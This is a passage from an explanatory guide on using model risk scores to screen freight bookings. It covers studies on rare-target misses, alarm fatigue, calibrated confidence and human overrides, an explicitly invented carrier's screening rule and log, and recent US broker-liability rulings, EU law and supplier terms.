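If 100 of 10,000 images are bad and *d′* is 2, a searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible uses a *t* of 50%, which puts the cut-off at 3.3. He misses about 90 of the bad images, raises about five false alarms and is right 99% of the time. With the hypothetical carrier's cost-loss threshold of 2.5%, the cut-off falls to about 1.5, and he misses about 30 bad images and raises about 700 false alarms. A manager who judges inspectors by how often they are right therefore encourages them to miss dangerous goods.

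How often each kind of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, 1% of the carrier's bookings hold undeclared dangerous goods of some kind, so any particular kind will be rarer.

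The effect could also spoil the random inspections the carrier uses to measure its misses. Bad containers are much rarer among passed containers than among flagged ones, so an inspector who knows a container comes from the random sample will expect to find nothing and may search less thoroughly. That would make the model look better than it is. The carrier can avoid this by mixing 1,430 randomly chosen passed containers with its 5,750 flagged ones and not telling inspectors which are which. About 11% of the combined list would be bad.

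### When most flags are false

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or less carefully, after many false alarms. About six in seven of the carrier's flags are false, so a clerk who dismisses a flag will usually be right. But a flagged container still has a 14% chance of being bad, well above the 2.5% threshold for opening it. If staff acted on only 14% of flags, chosen at random, they would find about 111 bad containers instead of 800.

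Frequent feedback can make people more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting one shifted more when they learned after every image whether they had been right. They suggest that people come to expect no target after repeatedly being told there wasn't one. Laboratory studies that give feedback after every image may therefore overstate this reluctance for workplaces where people rarely learn the outcome.

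However, false alarms don't always make people dismiss a system. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for mines with an automated detector. Those who did not know its false-alarm rate were more willing to report a mine when the detector gave many false alarms than when it gave few, although mines were equally common. People who knew the rate behaved almost the same in both cases. Telling inspectors how often flags are wrong may therefore help them use their own judgement.

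Staff can also miss an alert because they are busy, however much they trust the system. The analyst on duty before the East Palestine derailment missed one while handling alarms on three other trains.

### How displayed confidence changes reliance

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. The 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a question about coloured dots and its confidence in that answer, guessed whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The dots gave no useful clue, so only the confidence score could help. Each person did this 50 times with one of four kinds of AI.

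| Type of confidence | The AI was usually right when its confidence was | Correct guesses, first ten trials | Correct guesses, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust for confidence that was consistently too high or too low, but they had much more trouble adjusting for reversed confidence. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of participants still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. A company that shows a "risk score" beside a "trust score" should therefore not count on staff to learn from experience that the scales run in opposite directions.

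Freight clerks would probably learn more slowly than the participants in the experiment. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so participants saw many errors, and its confidence was so informative that someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. The carrier's clerks see few bad bookings and rarely find out what was in a container that passed.

Without such practice, people may respond more to how certain an AI claims to be than to whether it is right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. The difference in their ratings between correct and incorrect advice was only about half as large.

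*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI's confidence was exaggerated. This could happen if people would otherwise ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. This possible benefit is a poor reason to inflate a risk score, because the carrier also uses the percentage to calculate losses and would have to undo the exaggeration first.

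### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. These differences are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

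The result depended strongly on which was better alone. If it was the person, the combination beat both by 0.46, and if it was the AI, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
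| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Research suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no sound basis for overruling the AI, and their participation lowered accuracy by four points. A carrier should therefore test its clerks and its model separately on the same bookings before deciding which has the final say.

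The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because picking the better of two results after measuring them favours whichever one chance inflated. That could explain part of a small gap, but is unlikely to explain the large losses when the AI was stronger.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 newer papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The AI agents may have made mistakes in selecting and reading the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the results closely match those of the earlier review.

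### When overrides helped and when they hurt

These averages could suggest that staff should never overrule a model. Field experiments in logistics support a narrower conclusion.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha, studied a US car parts retailer. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from each store, and the company's buyers rejected more than half the suggestions. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the researchers had the retailer ignore the buyers' overrides in a random selection of stores and follow them in others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

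The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for these products, while buyers could ask supplier contacts how the products were selling. Most of the products were older, and the overrides lost money on those.

A packing experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found that when workers depart from instructions, it is sometimes better to change the instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, report that workers departed from the software's plan for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing overall. Sometimes a worker knew something the software did not. In other cases, the plan was too hard to carry out, for example because the items had to fit tightly into a small box.

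The researchers built a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the plan for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Olin Business School notes that larger boxes may cost more, but the company saves more through fewer delays.

Some people override much better than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. A company that measures only the average result of overrides could take away discretion from the few people who use it well.

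The carrier can test its clerks in a similar way to the retailer. Suppose they clear 1,000 flagged bookings a year without an inspection, and a computer picks 200 of those at random for inspectors to open anyway. If the clerks choose no better than chance, about 28 of the 200 will be bad. If inspectors find only 15, the clerks are choosing better than chance. But 7.5% of the containers they clear are still bad, three times the cost-loss threshold, so clearing them loses money. Overriding the flags saves money only if inspectors find fewer than five bad containers among the 200.

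### Which safeguards work

**Inserting known test cases** is the best-supported way to reduce misses, but it also increases false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a test by Wolfe's team in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers added ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but because false alarms also rose, they were only about as good as before at telling bags with targets from bags without. The extra images added 40% to the workload, and the benefit of such a block can wear off within a few dozen images.

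Chen and Howe studied whether test cases could replace a second reader in breast screening. They showed each image to one person instead of two and used the time saved for test images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Both hits and false alarms increased. In the first of their two small experiments, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. A miss costs the carrier 40 times as much as an inspection, so extra false alarms may be worth accepting. The carrier could add old bookings with known outcomes to the clerks' queue much more cheaply than it could load test containers with fireworks.

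**A second reviewer** helps less than one might expect. According to Chen and Howe, two people searching the same images had a miss rate no lower than the better searcher's, because they tended to miss the same targets. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. A second reviewer roughly doubles the staff time, so the carrier should at least give that person different evidence.

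Warnings and accountability are cheaper ways to reduce automation bias. In the same flight simulation, participants who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't. In another, making people responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced the bias. Chen and Howe report that making people slow down did not help in a difficult search task.

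**Giving reasons** has mixed results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone.

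Reasons that refer to specific evidence seem more useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing details from a quiz question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. In logistics, a clerk can check a reason like "declared weight is twice the usual weight for toys" but not one like "unusual booking pattern".

**Judging before seeing the score** gives the reviewer an independent opinion, but may make him reluctant to change it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, all participants judged first, and each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of accepting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to ignore advice they should have taken. Neither result shows whether judging first leads to better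 decisions than seeing the score immediately. If judging first adds two minutes to each of the carrier's 5,750 flags, it would take about 190 hours a year, so it would be sensible to try it on a random half of the flags before making it compulsory.

**Showing frequencies instead of percentages** takes almost no time. In the meta-analysis described earlier, it raised the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. This is evidence that people understand the number better, but not that they will open the right containers. The carrier can put "about 1 in 7 flagged bookings is bad" next to the flag, so that clerks also know how many false alarms to expect.

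**Limiting the number of alerts** by raising the threshold leaves more bad bookings unflagged. If the carrier raised its threshold from 5% to 7%, flags would fall from 5,750 to 3,750, but the number of bad bookings among them would fall from 800 to 640. If staff currently act on 70% of flags, true and false alike, they find 560 bad containers. They would have to act on 87.5% of the shorter list to find as many. The carrier should test whether staff would act on that many before it accepts more misses. Improving the model so that it raises fewer false flags would reduce the workload without missing more bad bookings.

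### When human review adds little

Suppliers and managers often answer doubts about a model by saying that a human reviews its output. Whether the review helps depends on what the reviewers know, how much time they have and what they can do about a problem.

A reviewer who sees only the score and the booking data the model used may have little to add. If he clears 30% of the carrier's flags and his choices are no better than chance, the carrier saves $862,500 on 1,725 inspections but releases 240 more bad containers, at a cost of $4.8 million. If he instead approves every flag and every pass, the decisions stay the same and the carrier still pays his wages. A clerk who contacts the shipper, however, can get new evidence.

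Spending even two minutes collecting and reading new evidence on each of the 94,250 passed bookings would take more than 3,100 hours a year, and two minutes is too short to call a manufacturer. If the carrier assigns one clerk to this job along with other work, the clerk will have to approve most passes unread. A log that records these as "reviewed" would then falsely reassure managers.

Even a reviewer with good evidence and enough time needs the authority to stop the shipment. If a clerk rightly suspects a container but the sales department overrules him, or nobody answers his request for a hold before the ship sails, the container travels anyway. If only half of his justified requests lead to a hold, the carrier loses half the benefit of his review, however accurate he is.

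## Write the operating rule and assign responsibility

A clerk who becomes suspicious of a container an hour before loading has no time to work out a threshold or find someone with the authority to stop it. The hypothetical carrier can settle both in advance by writing a one-page rule with a job title beside each line.

### The carrier's rule

The rule below is invented, like the carrier. It uses the three bands and the costs from earlier: $500 to open a container, $50 for a clerk's check and an average of $20,000 for a miss.

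**Invented example: screening rule for container bookings**

| Item | Rule | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | The container holds dangerous goods that the shipper had to declare and did not. The score is valid from booking to loading, and the system recalculates it after any change to the booking. | Dangerous-goods manager |
| Score | Probability from the supplier's model, version 4.2, checked against last year's inspections | Data analyst |
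| Data behind it | Booking text, route, declared weight and the shipper's record. Nothing from inside the container. | Data analyst |
| Limits | 0.64% and 9.2%, from the costs above. Review them yearly. | Finance manager |
| Below 0.64% | Release | Booking desk |
| 0.64% to 9.2% | Ask the shipper for photographs and a safety data sheet. Open the container if the answers raise concern. | Booking clerk |
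| Above 9.2% | Hold and open | Inspection supervisor |
| Fixed limit | No container from an unverified shipper next to the crew's quarters, whatever its score | Stowage planner |
| Stricter override | Any clerk may hold any container and must give a reason | Booking clerk |
| Looser override | Only on evidence that the model did not have, never because a ship is late or a customer is important. A computer picks one in five of these containers to open anyway. | Dangerous-goods manager or deputy |
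| Log | Score as seen, action, reason, person and outcome. Keep for ten years. | Data analyst |
| Random audit | 1,430 containers a year that would otherwise stay closed, mixed with the flagged ones | Inspection supervisor |
| Suspend the score if | The supplier changes the model before the carrier has compared versions, more than 5% of a day's bookings have no score, or the audit finds six bad containers within a year | Head of safety |
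| Fallback | Treat every booking as if it were in the middle band, starting with new shippers and listed cargo words | Duty manager |

Clerks need less authority to be strict than to be lenient because an unnecessary inspection costs far less than a missed bad container. The last column omits the sales department because its staff benefit when a container is released but don't bear the losses if it catches fire. The person who can suspend use of the score should not be the one who chose the supplier.

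The audit covers containers that clerks cleared as well as those that the system released. If it covered only those the system released, nobody would learn how often shippers persuade clerks to clear containers they shouldn't. The audit costs $715,000 a year, which is most of what the carrier saves by using three bands instead of one threshold, so a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut it.

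The limit is set at six finds so that chance alone rarely suspends a sound model. With 144 bad containers among about 94,900 unopened ones, the audit should find about two a year, and it would find six or more in about one year in 43. If the miss rate tripled, it would find six or more in about 63% of years. A lower limit would catch a failing model more often but also suspend a sound one more often.

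Without a score, the fallback is to use the base rate of 1%, which puts every booking in the middle band. A clerk's check then costs about $144 per booking on average, including later inspections and misses, compared with $200 for releasing the container and $500 for opening it. But the carrier receives about 274 bookings a day and its clerks normally check about 33, so the duty manager needs an order of priority and extra staff to call on. Bookings that nobody reaches before the ship sails should go into the log as "unscored", not as "low risk".

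Even if the clerks could keep up, a day without the score would cost about $23,000 more than a normal day. A fire in one released container should therefore prompt an immediate review, but it isn't enough on its own to suspend the score.

### What the log has to hold

Suppose the carrier releases a booking with a score of 0.3%, and the container catches fire two weeks later. The shipper's record now includes the fire, so the model gives the same booking a score of 12%. An investigator who looks up the score after the fire will think the carrier ignored a clear warning. The log therefore has to store the score the clerk saw, with the time and the model version.

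Storing only the latest score would also make the carrier's own tests of the model unreliable. Every shipper that inspectors had caught would have high scores on its old bookings, so the model would seem to have predicted offences that were added to its data only after inspectors found them.

Recording the reason for each action lets the carrier compare kinds of override. Inspectors might find that containers released after a manufacturer confirmed the contents are nearly always clean, while those released because "the shipper sent new photographs" are bad as often as before. The manager could then stop accepting photographs as a reason for release. Staff should choose the reason from a short list and add a note, and the system should lock the entry before anyone knows the outcome. Corrections should go in a new entry, so that nobody can rewrite the original reason after a fire.

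Most bookings are never opened, and the log should record their outcome as "not opened" instead of "clean". It should also record how the carrier learned of each outcome, because a problem found by the random audit counts differently in the miss-rate estimate from one found through a flag.

### Why a good decision can end badly

The carrier releases 84,250 containers in the lowest band, and 90 of them are bad. Each release costs an average of about $21 in losses and saves a $500 inspection. If one of the 90 catches fire, releasing it was still the right decision given what the carrier knew. Disciplining the person who approved it would teach others to hold low-risk containers too.

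A bad decision can also look good for years. Suppose a manager saves $50,000 by releasing 100 containers without inspection, each with a score of 45%. In the carrier's reliability table, only 36% of bookings with that score were bad, so about 36 of the containers hold undeclared dangerous goods, and the expected loss is $720,000. But each bad container has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a ship fire. The chance that none of them causes one is over 99%, so a company that judges the manager by results will probably reward him for the decision.

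It is fair to judge a single decision by whether the person followed the rule and used the evidence available at the time. Judging the rule itself requires looking at the results of all the decisions, including those the audit checked. If the 84,250 releases had included 500 bad containers instead of 90, the rule would need changing even if every clerk had acted correctly.

### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

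A court usually examines only the load that went wrong. This now matters more to freight brokers in the United States, because many of them used to have a defence that stopped such cases before trial. A 1994 law, the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, bars states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of trucking companies and brokers, with an exception for state authority over motor vehicle safety. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026) explains that federal appeals courts had long disagreed about whether the law blocked claims that a broker had carelessly hired an unsafe carrier.

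The case that settled this began with a crash in 2017, according to Legal Newsline. Shawn Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer on the shoulder of an Illinois highway when a truck operated by Caribe Transport II veered off the road and hit it. He lost a leg. The broker C.H. Robinson had arranged Caribe's load. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Supreme Court Ruling Puts Freight Broker Vetting Practices in Spotlight* describes Montgomery's claim that the broker should not have hired Caribe, which had a "conditional" federal safety rating and a history of problems with driver qualification, working hours, maintenance and crashes. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) assigns this rating after an investigation, and it is separate from the percentile scores described earlier. A carrier with a conditional rating may still operate.

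On 14 May 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Montgomery's claim could go ahead. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) quotes the main step in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion, that a duty to take ordinary care in choosing a carrier "concerns" motor vehicles, most obviously the trucks that will carry the goods. The claim therefore falls within the safety exception. C.H. Robinson had objected that such a broad exception would leave nothing of the general bar. Barrett answered that the bar still blocks state laws on prices, routes and services that are unrelated to safety.

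In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless and sent the case back to the appeals court in Chicago. According to Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*, the Court also assumed without deciding that the 1994 law would have blocked the claim if there were no safety exception. The law firm Vorys adds that the ruling doesn't make brokers liable regardless of fault or change the rules on lost or damaged cargo, so it gives little guidance on a load that a thief collects. The case was not about AI, and the Court did not say whether relying on a risk score counts as ordinary care.

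Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote separately that the case was close. He expected brokers to be able to defend themselves if they had acted reasonably and used reputable trucking companies, and he repeated Montgomery's lawyer's remark that a broker who asks carriers the hard questions should have no problem. He also accepted that lawsuits and insurance could be expensive even for brokers who win, but left that problem to Congress. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) identifies a second limit on liability in his opinion, proximate cause, which requires a close enough connection between the careless choice and the injury. These remarks are reassuring for careful brokers, but only two justices signed them, and state law will determine what reasonable care requires.

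### A carrier with a satisfactory rating

The first large test came two months later, in July 2026, when a jury in Dallas County, Texas, awarded $604 million over a 2021 crash in Mississippi. A tractor-trailer had run into stopped traffic on Interstate 20, and three people died. Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, reports that the jury put the largest share of responsibility on C.H. Robinson, which had again arranged the load. The broker responded that the trucking company, Lupus Superior, had a satisfactory safety rating.

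The plaintiffs argued that this was not enough. FleetOwner's *C.H. Robinson loses in $604 million nuclear verdict* reports that one influential argument was that C.H. Robinson had not checked carriers' scores in FMCSA's Safety Measurement System (SMS). Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case* says federal safety alerts had flagged the carrier for more than a year.

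The verdict does not establish that brokers must follow SMS scores. The jury also heard that the driver was ill and had asked to stop, and that C.H. Robinson let the delivery go ahead. Nobody can tell from the total award how much weight the jury gave the scores. Cannon reports in *C.H. Robinson warns of 'soaring' transportation costs if record nuclear verdict stands* that the company is appealing. One jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts.

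Still, the verdict shows the risk of stopping at one favourable grade. An SMS percentile is a poor estimate of the chance that a given truck will crash, especially for a small company, but a jury may well decide that the broker should have asked about an alert. A broker who hires the carrier anyway should record the alert and the answer. A note such as "Two of three violations were for a broken lamp, and the carrier sent the repair invoice" would be far easier to defend than an empty field.

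FreightWaves' *The carrier vetting tech stack is the new line of defense*, published the day after the Supreme Court's ruling, urges brokers to keep timestamped records of the data they had and who reviewed them. It warns that courts will also see whether a broker followed its own criteria. An ambitious rule that staff ignore can therefore be worse than a modest one they follow. For example, searching six federal databases for each of 50 loads a day would take 300 searches, or ten hours of work at two minutes each.

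The Court did not require brokers to buy software, although FreightWaves concludes that they need to. A small broker with a few regular carriers could keep the same record in a spreadsheet. The article lists SMS percentiles among the free public data, but those of freight carriers are no longer public, so a log entry should name their source. One product the article describes combines crashes, SMS percentiles and other data into a risk score from 0 to 100. A broker who checks that score and then the percentiles has partly looked at the same evidence twice.

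Brokers also cannot avoid the problem by directing the drivers themselves. Vorys notes that a broker who controls too closely how a carrier does its work can become liable for the carrier's own negligence. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes brokers as walking a tightrope between too little checking and too much control. A written rule can help if it governs which carriers the broker hires but leaves the carriers in charge of the driving.

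The carrier's rule specifies ten years because lawsuits can go on for many years. The Dallas verdict came more than five years after the crash, and Montgomery's case was still going after nine. Companies that delete their logs after three years could lose their best evidence before they need it.

### European law

The European Union has rules on scores and on AI, but most freight scoring falls outside the strictest parts of both.

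The first set comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and the banks decided on the loans. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument could leave people unprotected when one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

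Article 22 protects people, so it does not apply to a score for a container or a large exporter's booking. It could apply to a score for a self-employed driver with one truck, if brokers refuse him work mainly because of the score. This is an inference from the ruling, since the Court did not have a freight case before it. If it is right, the log matters to the supplier too, because a record of frequent, well-founded overrides would be evidence that brokers do not draw strongly on the score.

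The most relevant duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider of such a system must state its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

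Scoring cargo or trucking companies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system that assigns work to drivers based on their behaviour, or evaluates their performance, can count as a high-risk employment system. According to the Act's preamble, systems that customs services use for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems. A fixed points formula that people wrote by hand, like SMS, would probably not count as AI under the Act.

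An amendment postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The hypothetical carrier probably has no duty under these articles, but it can still use them as a checklist for its supplier. Its own rule already covers stated accuracy and the authority to override.

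### What suppliers disclaim

A supplier's contract often leaves the customer responsible for checking the output. For example, under the December 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI provides services such as ChatGPT "as is", warns that output may not always be accurate, and makes the user responsible for evaluating it, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI also limits its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months. Businesses buy under separate terms, and a large carrier may be able to negotiate better ones.

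The hypothetical carrier is unlikely to find a supplier that accepts the whole risk of a ship fire, but it may be able to negotiate the contract terms that its operating rule depends on. It can't compare two versions of the model unless the supplier gives notice of a change and runs both for a while. It also can't keep a record of the scores its staff saw if the contract forbids exporting them or lets the supplier delete them when the contract ends.
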